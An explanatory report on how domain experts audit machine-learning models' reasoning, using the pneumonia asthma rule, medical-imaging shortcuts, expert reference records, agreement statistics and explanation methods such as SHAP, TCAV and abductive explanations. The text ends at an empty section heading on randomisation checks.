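# Auditing a model's reasoning with domain experts

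## What it means to check a model's reasoning against expert knowledge

A machine-learning model turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood tests, into a prediction, such as a probability of death. Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts cases held back from training. In an explanatory audit (the practice has no settled name), experts in the subject read an account of how the model reaches its predictions and compare it with their own understanding of the problem. This is useful because a model can predict well for reasons that an expert would reject or has missed. It can be hard to tell which has happened, as a case from medicine shows.

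### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a group of physicians and computer scientists, many of them in Pittsburgh, tried to learn which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data on 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts picked 46 variables that might affect survival, including asthma, and the team built eight models to predict death from a patient's findings on admission. One method produced if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, then risk is high." *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how this method worked.

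On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also produced an unexpected rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Caruana, who had worked on the original project, reported the rule two decades later with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They found the same pattern when they trained a modern model on the 14,199 patients.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes how doctors explained why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. The doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but after some thought they told the team that the pattern was probably true of the data. They reasoned that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals treat them as high-risk from the start and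 may send them straight to intensive care, which together lowers their death rate. The 2015 paper states the intensive-care explanation as fact, whereas the 2017 account hedges it with "probably" at several steps. Neither reports how many asthma patients went to intensive care, so the explanation is best read as informed clinical judgement.

Acting on the pattern would still have hurt people. The team wanted a model to help decide which patients to admit. A model with this rule would label asthma patients as low-risk, so they would be treated at home, without the fast, aggressive care that produced the low death rate.

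### Why accuracy on held-out data could not show the fault

The team did test its models on patients held back from training. It split the 14,199 cases at random, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. But every patient in both parts had been in hospital, and the asthma patients in the test set had received the same special care as those in the training set. A little probability makes the problem plain. Write x for a patient's findings and c for the care the patient gets. What a model learns from such records is

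P(death | x) = Σ P(death | x, c) · P(c | x), summed over the kinds of care c.

The second factor, P(c | x), reflects the usual practice of the hospitals that supplied the data. A model that helps decide who gets admitted changes this factor. For an asthma patient sent home, the relevant probability is P(death | x, home), and a database of inpatients contains no data on it.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 90% of asthma inpatients get intensive care and 5% of those die, while the other 10% get ordinary ward care and 20% of those die. The overall death rate for asthma inpatients is 6.5%, compared with 11% for all patients. A random test sample will show roughly the same 6.5%, so a model that predicts 6.5% scores well. The death rate for the same people at home might be 10% or 30%, but the test score would be the same either way. The model therefore scores better on the test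 for having learned the rule that asthma lowers risk. Caruana (2022) makes this point about the whole family of such patterns in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They added that the ideal remedy, a trial randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, would be unethical, and that high accuracy was probably necessary but not sufficient for a useful decision aid. The asthma rule revealed a particular group of patients for whom the assumption about risk at home looked false.

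Better data can narrow the gap. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients treated either in hospital or as outpatients. It counted death within 30 days, severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes. Under that definition, a patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care no longer looks low-risk. But doctors had still chosen who went home, presumably because they judged those patients fit to go.

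The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which have hundreds of learned weights that nobody can read as reasons. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.) On the inpatient data the lead was only about 0.02. The team decided against using the networks on patients because it worried about what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network would then recommend sending them home. Caruana and colleagues say the asthma problem alone would not have ruled the networks out, because it could be fixed in ways such as retraining without the asthma patients. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could see the weight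 and change it.

The 2015 model gave some support to this worry. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and researchers on the original project had noticed neither pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive care was again the cause, and proposed editing both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

### Model, experts and the place of use

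It is easy to confuse what the model uses, what experts believe, and what holds where people will use the model. In the pneumonia case, the model used asthma as a sign of lower risk, while the doctors believed that asthma raises risk. What holds depends on how the model is used. Caruana contrasts the admission decision with an insurer forecasting deaths to set prices and reserves. The insurer's customers will still receive the usual care, so the lower figure is correct for the insurer. The same figure, from the same model and data, is dangerous for the admission decision.

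In this report, a disagreement is a mismatch between how a model uses a feature and how experts expect that feature to matter. Two different predictions for one patient do not by themselves count as a disagreement. A disagreement does not establish what is true where the model is used. The model may have fitted noise, or the feature may be standing in for something else. The experts may be wrong, or they may be right about a different quantity. The doctors, for example, were thinking of the danger of asthma without prompt treatment, while the model had learned the death rate with such treatment. The explanation of the model may also be inaccurate, in which case there may be no disagreement to resolve.

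Caruana and colleagues faced this uncertainty even with a feature as simple as age. Their model's risk estimate jumped a little after 65 and again after 85. They could not tell whether the jumps came from overfitting, from other variables, measured or unmeasured, or from something real such as retirement and a change of insurer, and they left the question open. In general, a disagreement between a model and experts seems to prove only that something needs explaining. Agreement deserves some caution too, since a model trained on records of doctors' decisions can easily share the doctors' mistakes.

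Two definitions follow from this:

- A spurious disagreement is one in which the model relies on a signal that will not hold, or should not count, where the model is to be used.
- A legitimate disagreement is one in which the model relies on a real and usable relationship that the experts misjudged or did not know.

By these definitions, a disagreement can be spurious even when the pattern behind it is true of the data, as the asthma disagreement is for deciding admissions. The tests for classifying disagreements are in "Deciding whether a disagreement is spurious or legitimate".

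As Caruana remarks, nobody needs medical training to find the asthma rule suspicious, but the team needed doctors to explain why the pattern might exist. Without that explanation, the team could not have known whether to delete the rule, keep it, or look for others like it.

### Explanations and how to judge them

In an audit, an explanation is any account of what drives a model's output that a person can read. A glass-box model supplies one directly, because a person can read its rules or curves without a separate explanation method. The rule learner of the 1990s was a glass-box model, and so was the 2015 model, which adds up one risk curve per variable and a handful of terms for pairs of variables. Asthma has its own term in the 2015 model, so an editor can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less safe, because the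 terms for correlated variables can then capture part of asthma's effect.

Most image classifiers and language models offer nothing this easy to read, so auditors need a separate method. The most common methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature or image region contributed to an output. For an image, software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, points out that these maps show where the important pixels are but give little information about what the model detected there.

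Auditors often hope to catch shortcuts, which are signals that predict the label in the data at hand but are not part of the problem to be solved. DeGrave collects several examples from medical imaging. Systems meant to detect a collapsed lung relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after finding the condition. A skin-cancer detector on the European market responded in part to the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. A pneumonia model relied on which hospital had taken the X-ray, which it could infer from the left and right markers on the film.

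The last example involves a confounder, a third factor that produces an association between a feature and the outcome. If one hospital sees more pneumonia than another and also uses a different marker, the hospital is the confounder and the marker is the shortcut. An auditor also has to ask about factors like the intensive care in the asthma case. Many statisticians would call that care a mediator rather than a confounder, because asthma leads to the care and the care leads to survival. They reserve "confounder" for a common cause, such as the hospital.

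A good explanation can be good in different ways. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), in *T-FIX*, a set of tests for explanations written by language models, separate three:

| Quality | What it asks of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Does it correctly report what drives the model's output? |
| Plausible | Does it seem reasonable to a reader? |
| Expert-aligned | Does its reasoning match the criteria experts use for the task? |

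Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model might correctly predict sepsis from a patient's demeanour and report this reasoning faithfully and coherently, but its explanation would have low expert alignment because clinicians would have looked first at age and temperature. The asthma rule had a different combination of these qualities. It was perfectly faithful, because it was the model itself, but it was neither plausible nor aligned with what the doctors believed.

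Havaldar and colleagues present expert alignment as a test of whether a model's reasoning is grounded in established scientific knowledge, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as a test of truth. Their scoring gives zero to any claim that matches none of the experts' criteria, so a discovery the experts had not made would score the same as an irrelevant claim. An audit therefore has to treat low alignment as a reason to investigate.

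### An early form: explanatory debugging

The idea of people inspecting and correcting a model's reasons has a history outside medicine. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed it for ordinary users of software that learns from them, and *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) developed principles and a prototype. The system explains each prediction, and the user corrects the explanation. The prototype sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders and showed which words it relied on. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar to change a word's weight. Explanations had to be sound (true to the model) and complete (leaving out nothing important) without overwhelming the reader. Soundness here is close to what the table calls faithfulness.

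In a test with 77 participants, those who saw explanations scored 52% higher on understanding the system than those who could only label messages, and each of their corrections improved the classifier up to twice as much. But when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word as a feature, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher (0.94 against 0.87 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1), because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages.

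One principle of explanatory debugging was always to honour the user's feedback. That suits a personal mail folder, where the user decides what belongs in it. It does not suit pneumonia, where an expert's correction can be wrong. This is the main difference between explanatory debugging and an explanatory audit.

### Who carries out an audit, and in what order

Developers audit their own models before release, as the pneumonia team did. Outside auditors examine other people's systems. Clinicians review models and must also decide whether to trust them with their patients. Scientists may care less about the model than about what it has found in the data. DeGrave, who also audited the dermatology classifiers described under "Finding disagreements in image classifiers", adds regulators and patients to those who could use the results. He also criticizes much existing work as cursory. For example,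 several groups that built COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays published one to three heat maps each and did not involve domain experts.

In a fuller audit, the auditors choose expert reviewers and write down what the experts expect, as a reference. They then choose a form of explanation and test whether it is faithful to the model. They compare the explanation with the reference, list the disagreements, and investigate whether each one is spurious or legitimate. If the model seems to have found something new, they look for confirmation in other data. Finally, someone has to edit the model, retrain it, restrict its use, or revise the experts' beliefs.

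## Choosing reviewers and recording what they expect

An expert reference is the record of what the experts expect, which auditors later compare with the model's logic. Published accounts of the pneumonia project mention no such record. The doctors explained the asthma rule after seeing it, which did little harm because almost everyone already believes asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients. If the feature had been less familiar, doctors who saw the model's answer first could easily have found a reason for it and come to feel they had expected it.

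### Why the expectations come first

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) reported that people who learned how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. They also changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. This complicates an audit, where experts have to say which facts were relevant.

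The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's work, with one of the failures from 2025. A 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff is closer to an audit because it dealt with the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of that study, which succeeded with 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. It is unclear how large the effect would be in a model audit, but warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little, and writing expectations down first takes little effort.

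Recording what experts expect beforehand also provides the only good evidence that a finding surprised them. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, argue that researchers should collect expert predictions before a study and compare the result with the average prediction. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes the platform they launched to do this. Auditors need a similar record of the experts' expectations if they later want to claim that a model taught the experts something.

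Reviewers may also defer to the model, dropping an earlier opinion because the model seems to know better, even though they remember the opinion correctly, as someone with hindsight bias would not. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, cite a 2020 study of skin-cancer diagnosis as an example of clinicians overriding their own accurate judgements. They add that an explanation can persuade people just by offering a plausible rationalization. Hindsight bias and deference both hide disagreements, so a reference made afterwards will tend to make the model look closer to expert knowledge than it is.

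Each entry should give the patients, the care they receive, the outcome, the expected direction, the expert's confidence and the reason. In the asthma case, "Asthma raises risk" would be too short because it leaves out the treatment. Experts should be free to answer "no expectation", since a forced guess would later look like a disagreement. The auditors should date the record and then leave it unchanged. An expert who remembers something relevant after seeing the model's logic can add a second, dated entry.

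### Forms of reference

The right form depends mostly on what the explanation of the model will look like.

| Form | What the expert supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of patient subgroups | How risky patients fitting a description are, compared with the average patient | The expert may know outcomes only under usual care |
| Expected directions of effect | Whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction | Misses bends in a curve and combinations of features |
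| Marked image regions | An outline of the part of the image that matters | Gives the place but not what to look for there |
| Lists of criteria | The findings an expert would use for the task | A real discovery matches nothing on the list |
| Hierarchies of concepts | Which specific things belong under which general ones | Covers categories but not causes |

Subgroup ratings suit models made of rules, as in the clinician survey under "Finding disagreements in rules and risk curves". Directions of effect are quicker to collect, and a doctor could probably give them for all 46 pneumonia variables in one sitting. Comparing them with the model's behavior would have revealed the asthma rule but not the small jumps in risk after 65 and 85, because the overall direction for age was as expected. Criteria suit written explanations, and T-FIX, the set of tests by Havaldar and colleagues, uses them.

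A comparison can be spoiled if the reference and the explanation take different forms. Sanchez and Yu cite SPEX, a method that finds combinations of words that jointly drive a language model's answer. Its developers compared these combinations with supporting facts that people had marked in the text. But the people had marked words without grouping them, so an overlap shows that SPEX found relevant words, but not that it combined them correctly. Sanchez and Yu recommend formats that experts already use, such as equations, logical statements or standard scoring sheets, so that reviewers can concentrate on the logic. They also warn that sticking too closely to familiar formats could prevent a method from presenting an unfamiliar kind of insight.

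### Abstraction Alignment

Hierarchies of concepts need more explanation, because the comparison involves some calculation. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, start from the assumption that a model's uncertainty reflects the categories it has learned. If a model has learned something like the human category of fruit, it should confuse apples with other fruits more often than with motorcycles. Their method has five steps:

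1. Take an existing hierarchy for the subject and write it as a graph, with links from specific concepts to general ones and no loops.
2. Match each output the model can give to a concept in the graph.
3. Run the model on one case and give each matched concept the probability that the model assigned to it.
4. Add the probabilities upwards, so that "flower" receives the total for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.
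5. Repeat this for every case in the dataset and calculate summary measures.

The main measure, abstraction match, uses entropy, a number that is zero when all the probability sits on one concept and grows as the probability spreads out. For values v at one level of the graph,

H = −Σ v log v.

Abstraction match is the average drop in entropy, H, from a lower level of the hierarchy to a higher one. Boggust and colleagues show three images for which the model split its probability roughly 60/20/20 among three classes. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.95 for each. For the first image, all three classes were trees, so the parent "tree" gets all the probability, H falls to zero, and the hierarchy accounts for all of the confusion. For the second, the classes had three different parents, so H stays at 0.95. For the third, the classes were shark, whale and dolphin. If shark had the 60%, the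 parents "fish" and "aquatic mammals" get 60% and 40%, and H falls only to about 0.67.

Two other measures help locate a problem. Concept co-confusion is high when the model often splits its probability evenly between two particular concepts. Subgraph preference is the share of cases in which the highest value in one part of the graph is greater than the highest value in another.

The first case study used ResNet20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. The classifier labeled 67.7% of test images correctly. On nearly half the images, it concentrated its probability on a single class or broad concept, and these images accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. On almost a quarter, it spread its probability over at least four separate concepts, and these images accounted for half of its mistakes. Most of the mistakes were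 therefore more serious than confusing two kinds of tree. Images of people were an exception, since 74% of the uncertainty over babies, boys, girls, men and women disappeared when those classes were combined into "people".

The hierarchy arguably caused some of the mismatches. CIFAR-100 puts exactly five classes under each broad concept, so vehicles are split into two arbitrary groups. Sharks and whales are not closely related, but they look alike in a picture 32 pixels wide. An auditor might look for better images if the categories need to be biological, or redraw the hierarchy if they only need to be visual.

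For the second case study, three language-model researchers examined how older models such as BERT and GPT-2 completed sentences about people's occupations and about places. The reference hierarchy came from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and held over 1,500 concepts for occupations alone. One researcher accepted that the models confused journalist with photographer, since the two jobs often appear together, but was surprised that they also confused lawyer with painter. The group suspected that accidents in the training text were the cause but had not yet checked. The results also depended heavily on how much of the hierarchy was compared. When Boggust and colleagues compared one specific answer with one general answer, the larger BERT model preferred the specific one in 42% to 72% of cases, depending on the task. When they compared whole regions of the hierarchy,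 the figure was 82% to nearly 100%.

The third study examined the labels in a dataset instead of a model. Developers use the dataset, a public set of patient records called MIMIC-III, to train and test many models that assign medical codes. Four medical coding experts reviewed 3,372 of its hospital notes, using the ICD-9 disease classification as the hierarchy (21,116 concepts on seven levels). Each concept's value was the number of codes that hospital staff had assigned under it. The experts found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, and too many "other" and "unspecified" codes. Professional coders try to avoid these, partly because insurers want specific ones. A model trained on these labels could learn to overuse vague codes too. The World Health Organization had made codes more specific in the next version of the classification, which suggests that the experts had noticed a real weakness.

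These exploratory studies involved seven experts in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes and made no comparison with another method. A more serious limit for auditors, which Boggust and colleagues acknowledge, is that Abstraction Alignment can measure little when a model is confidently correct. For example, an X-ray classifier may put 99% of its probability on the right answer because it recognises the hospital from a marker, and the hierarchy would not reveal that shortcut. The method compares a model's outputs with human categories, so auditors still need an explanation of what produced those outputs.

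### Who reviews, and under what conditions

The best reviewers know how the data were produced as well as what the data mean. A doctor knows the disease, but a radiographer may know why one hospital's films carry a different marker, and coders were needed to see what was wrong with the "unspecified" labels. "Finding disagreements in image classifiers" describes an interdisciplinary panel. Mixed panels need to agree on terms because, as Sanchez and Yu point out, "bias" means a systematic error of an estimator to a statistician and a question of fairness to a regulator.

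Sanchez and Yu's advice on reviewers is part of TRUST, a scheme that grades interpretation methods in five tiers. The tiers cover whether an explanation is accurate and relevant to the task, whether experts can check it, whether different people understand it in the same way, whether the method works on other data, and whether its findings lead to confirmed real-world results. For expert checking, Sanchez and Yu want reviewers who are independent, established and trusted sources of knowledge in the field. They also want procedures that counter confirmation bias, such as blinded review and negative controls, which are items that should fail review if the reviewers' judgements are meaningful.

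Sanchez and Yu's model case is a study of heart muscle. In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on data from 29,661 people to predict from genetic variants whether the heart's left ventricle had a high or low mass. According to Sanchez and Yu, cardiovascular biologists then reviewed the genes and gene pairs that the model had picked out. The review was blinded, with mid-ranked and random interactions as negative controls. The controls were especially important because the model's balanced accuracy was only 55%, where guessing gives 50%. If the biologists had found 15 of 20 top-ranked pairs plausible but also 14 of 20 random pairs (these numbers are invented), their judgments would have given little support to the model's ranking. Yu is an author of both papers, so this is not an outside endorsement, though she and Sanchez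 gave the underlying method only a "partial" grade for expert checking, partly because very large pools of candidates still strain the biologists' time.

Auditors can blind reviewers to the model's accuracy, its developer and the patient's actual outcome, as well as to the source of each item. They can also release material in steps, so that reviewers record their expectations first, then see the explanation, and then the outcome. XAI-Refine, under "Deciding whether a disagreement is spurious or legitimate", uses this kind of staged disclosure. Each reviewer should also get the items in a different random order, so that fatigue does not always affect the same ones. Repeating a few items helps to check whether reviewers judge the same item the same way each time.

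There seems to be no standard number of reviewers. Auditors need at least two to measure agreement, and a third helps them tell one unusual opinion from a real split. Reviewers should rate independently before they discuss, because a group can quickly settle on the view of its most senior member. In the MIMIC-III study, two of the four experts were colleagues and chose to interview together, so their comments should count as less than two independent opinions. Discussion after rating is still useful because it brings out reasons that a rating form does not.

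When experts disagree, averaging their answers is usually a mistake. If half expect a feature to raise risk and half expect it to lower risk, the average is "no effect", which none of them believes. The auditors should keep the separate answers and find out why they differ. In the MIMIC-III study, a hospital coder thought it made sense that heart disease and diabetes were so common in data from a large hospital. The two colleagues, who oversee coding nationally, worried that a model trained on these data would fail in specialist clinics. They were thinking of different settings, and an audit for either setting can use the matching answer as its reference. Where a split has no such explanation, the reference should record that expert opinion is divided, and the auditors cannot then report that the model disagrees with the experts on that feature.

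### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The share of items on which two reviewers agree can mislead, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer gave each answer at the same overall rate but answered independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

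Suppose two doctors each judge whether 40 features raise the risk of death:

| | Doctor B: raises | Doctor B: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: raises** | 24 | 4 |
| **Doctor A: does not** | 6 | 6 |

Doctors A and B agree on 30 of 40 features, so p_o = 0.75. Doctor A answers "raises" 70% of the time and Doctor B 75% of the time, so p_e = 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, well below the raw agreement of 75%.

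Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two doctors both answer "raises" for 36 of 40 features, and each alone answers "raises" for two of the other four. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is about −0.05, so it is better to report the whole table along with kappa. Kappa also does not measure correctness, since two doctors with the same training can make the same mistakes and agree perfectly.

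### How many explanations to review

Suppose a fault is visible in 2% of a model's explanations and a reviewer reads 100 of them, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them shows the fault is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the reviewer recognises the fault only half the time, each explanation has a 1% chance of revealing it, and the chance of catching it at least once falls to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The reviewer would need to read 299 explanations to raise that chance to 95%.

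Even 63% may be too high, because the calculation treats each case as an independent chance to recognise the fault. A reviewer who has never heard of surgical ink on skin photographs may miss it every time. If half of reviewers always recognise the fault and the other half never do, the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer catches it is half of 87%, or about 43%, and adding cases cannot raise it above 50%. A second reviewer from another discipline would then help more than another hundred cases.

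Auditors can also target particular cases instead of relying only on random selection. Sanchez and Yu suggest cases near the model's decision boundary, where a small change would flip the prediction, and cases from high-risk groups. They also suggest grouping explanations with similar logic so that experts can review each pattern once. If the fault appears in 10% of the explanations in a targeted group, a reviewer who recognises it half the time has a 92% chance of catching it at least once in only 50 cases. But a targeted sample does not show how common the fault is overall, so it makes sense to keep some random cases as well.

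### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general framework by Raji and colleagues into a full audit procedure for hospitals and developers. The procedure is broader than an explanatory audit because it covers any error that could harm patients. But it also counts a correct output as an error when the output clearly comes from flawed reasoning, because this signals a high risk of later mistakes.

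| Stage | Developer | User, such as a hospital | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the intended use | Checks that the use fits the local task and defines the intended impact | Statements of intended use and impact |
| Mapping | Lists risks known from the training data and earlier evidence | Maps the clinical task and its risks | Failure analysis with ranked risks |
| Artifact collection | Describes the training and test data | Describes the local data | Data sheets, data flow diagram, model summary, past evaluations, heat maps |
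| Testing | Examines errors and subgroups and tries to make the model fail | Does the same, as far as access allows | Test results |
| Reflection | Retrains the model, moves its threshold or changes its intended use | Adds human oversight, limits use or withdraws the system | Audit summary report and a plan for the next audit |

Each side handles what it can change. A hospital usually cannot alter the model, but it can decide which patients the model is used for and who checks the result.

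Auditors record the expert reference at the mapping stage, as a list of expected failures. Failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering, starts with a map of the task. For each step, the auditors ask what could go wrong and what would follow. They then rank each risk by severity, by how often it is likely to occur and by how easily staff would detect it, and combine the rankings into a risk priority number. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, an audit of a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays, severity and occurrence each ran from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and an occurrence of 4 meant several times a day. The auditor left out detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures. Liu and colleagues stress that the number only ranks risks and does not measure safety, and they acknowledge that failure analysis has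 problems with reproducibility and completeness.

Auditors begin testing by looking for common features among the model's false alarms and missed cases, using heat maps or similar tools to help. They then test subgroups, both the usual ones, such as age and sex, and those that experts consider risky for this task. The subgroups experts choose often need extra labelling, because hospital records may not note details such as whether a chest drain is visible. Finally, auditors alter inputs or seek out hard cases to see what makes the model fail.

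In the hip audit, the review of errors found an unusual number of abnormal bones and joints, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. The auditor labelled every such case in the dataset and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results like this as tentative until confirmed in a larger sample, because small groups and repeated testing produce false alarms. If further monitoring confirmed the problem, the hospital could exclude patients with deformed hips from the system's intended use.

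The procedure is a proposal with one worked example, and its authors leave open who should carry it out, because few people have both the clinical and the technical skills. They favour a joint audit by developers and users. They also suggest that hospitals agree on "hard stops", minimum levels of performance below which staff withdraw the system at once. As with writing down expectations, setting these limits before seeing the results makes it harder for a hospital to explain away bad ones.

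## Choosing an explanation and testing whether it is faithful

Once the experts' expectations are on record, the auditors need an explanation of the model's logic to compare with those expectations. The kind of explanation they choose limits what the experts can notice. The auditors also need to test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

### What experts can judge from each kind of explanation

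An expert reading a glass-box model's risk curve can judge its direction, its shape and any jumps across the whole range of patients. But each curve shows a feature's contribution after the model has accounted for the others. If two blood tests both measure kidney function, the model may assign most of the effect to one, and the curve for the other may look flat or slope the wrong way, so a kidney specialist would need to see both curves together.

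For other models, auditors often use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The payout is the gap between the model's prediction for one patient and its average prediction, and the players are the features. Suppose a model uses only age and blood pressure (the numbers are invented):

| Features supplied | Predicted risk of death |
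|---|---|
| Neither | 11% |
| Age only | 16% |
| Blood pressure only | 21% |
| Both | 36% |

Adding age first raises the prediction by 5 points, and adding it after blood pressure raises it by 15, so age gets a score of 10, the average. Adding blood pressure raises the prediction by 10 points if it goes first and 20 if it goes second, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 25 points, the difference between 11% and 36%. With more features, the software averages over every order or a sample of orders. Most models cannot run with a value missing, so the software substitutes values from other patients and averages the predictions.

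A doctor can judge from these scores whether age and blood pressure should raise this patient's risk, and whether blood pressure should matter more. The scores don't show her that the two reinforce each other, because a model that always added 10 points for this age and 15 for this blood pressure would produce the same scores. Software can calculate interactions separately, but the usual bar chart leaves them out.

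LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. An expert can judge much the same things from them as from SHAP scores, though the two are on different scales.

For images, software can calculate how much the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This quantity is the gradient, and a heat map of it is the simplest saliency map. A radiologist can use the map to judge whether the model was sensitive to the right part of the film, which may be enough to catch reliance on a hospital's marker. But as DeGrave noted, the radiologist can't tell from the map what the model detected in that part. Counterfactual images, which are altered so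 that the prediction changes, can help identify it (see "Finding disagreements in image classifiers").

Concept tests start from the expert's vocabulary instead of from pixels. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known one, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in 2018. It has four steps:

1. Collect images that show a concept, such as a type of bleeding in the eye, and a set of random images.
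2. Run the model on both sets, record the activity in one of its layers, and find the direction, v, that best separates the two sets.
3. For each image in a class, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for the class. The calculation is S = ∇h(a) · v, where a is the layer's activity for the image and h turns that activity into the class score.
4. Report the share of images in the class for which S is positive.

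If S is positive for 80 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.8. Almost any set of images produces a direction, so users repeat the test with different random images to check whether the score differs from chance.

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the concepts that doctors use scored high. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the TCAV scores suggested a reason. A sign typical of mild disease scored high for grade 1, but so did a pattern of small haemorrhages and aneurysms more typical of grade 2. After seeing this, a doctor wanted to tell the model to give that pattern less weight for grade 1. A heat map could hardly have prompted such a specific objection. But TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thought to collect, so it would reveal reliance on surgical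 ink only if an auditor already suspected ink. The score also counts images without measuring how strongly the concept affects each one.

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, define a minimal sufficient feature set, which logicians call an abductive explanation, as a minimal set of a patient's features that is enough to fix the model's decision. Any other patient with the same values for those features is guaranteed to get the same decision, whatever the rest of the record contains. Suppose a model predicts high risk when a patient has at least two of fever, low blood pressure and confusion, and one patient has all three. The software first drops confusion and checks whether any patient with fever and low blood pressure could get a different decision. None could, so it leaves confusion out. It then drops low blood pressure too, but a patient with fever alone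 would get a different decision, so it puts low blood pressure back. The result is fever and low blood pressure, though either of the other two pairs would also be a minimal sufficient set.

An expert can judge whether those findings ought to settle the matter, but when several sets of findings are each sufficient, seeing one set doesn't tell her which is "the" reason. This makes alignment hard to measure. Sonna and Grastien first counted a diagnosis as aligned only if every sufficient set contained a "critical property", a combination of findings that should settle the diagnosis by itself. By that standard, the best of three models on a breast-cancer dataset was aligned in only about 14% of 180 critical cases, although all three models predicted all of those cases correctly. On a heart-disease dataset with 37 critical cases, the figure was over 94% for the best model and about 86% for the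 worst. Sonna and Grastien then proposed a looser standard, which requires only one sufficient set to contain the critical property. In the fever example, doctors who regard low blood pressure with confusion as decisive would find the model misaligned by the strict standard and aligned by the loose one.

Sonna and Grastien took the critical properties from the training data, as combinations that never appeared in the opposite class. No clinician supplied them, so the percentages do not measure agreement with clinicians. Sonna and Grastien acknowledge that such rules need careful validation. The same procedure would be useful for comparing a small model's logic with stated criteria if the rules came from an expert reference.

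### How an unfaithful explanation misleads

If an explanation wrongly shows that asthma raises the predicted risk of death, doctors will agree with it and miss the dangerous rule from the pneumonia project, that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors will also object to things the model does not do, such as treating low blood pressure as a sign of lower risk, if the explanation wrongly shows them, and the team may then change a sound model. Ordinary testing would not reveal either error because neither affects the model's accuracy.

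A data scientist interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) had seen two explanations of a loan model's prediction conflict. One showed that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing the loan, and the other showed that it counted towards approving it. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. The model and the applicant were the same, so the apparent disagreement with expert knowledge came entirely from the choice of explanation method.

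### Randomisation checks

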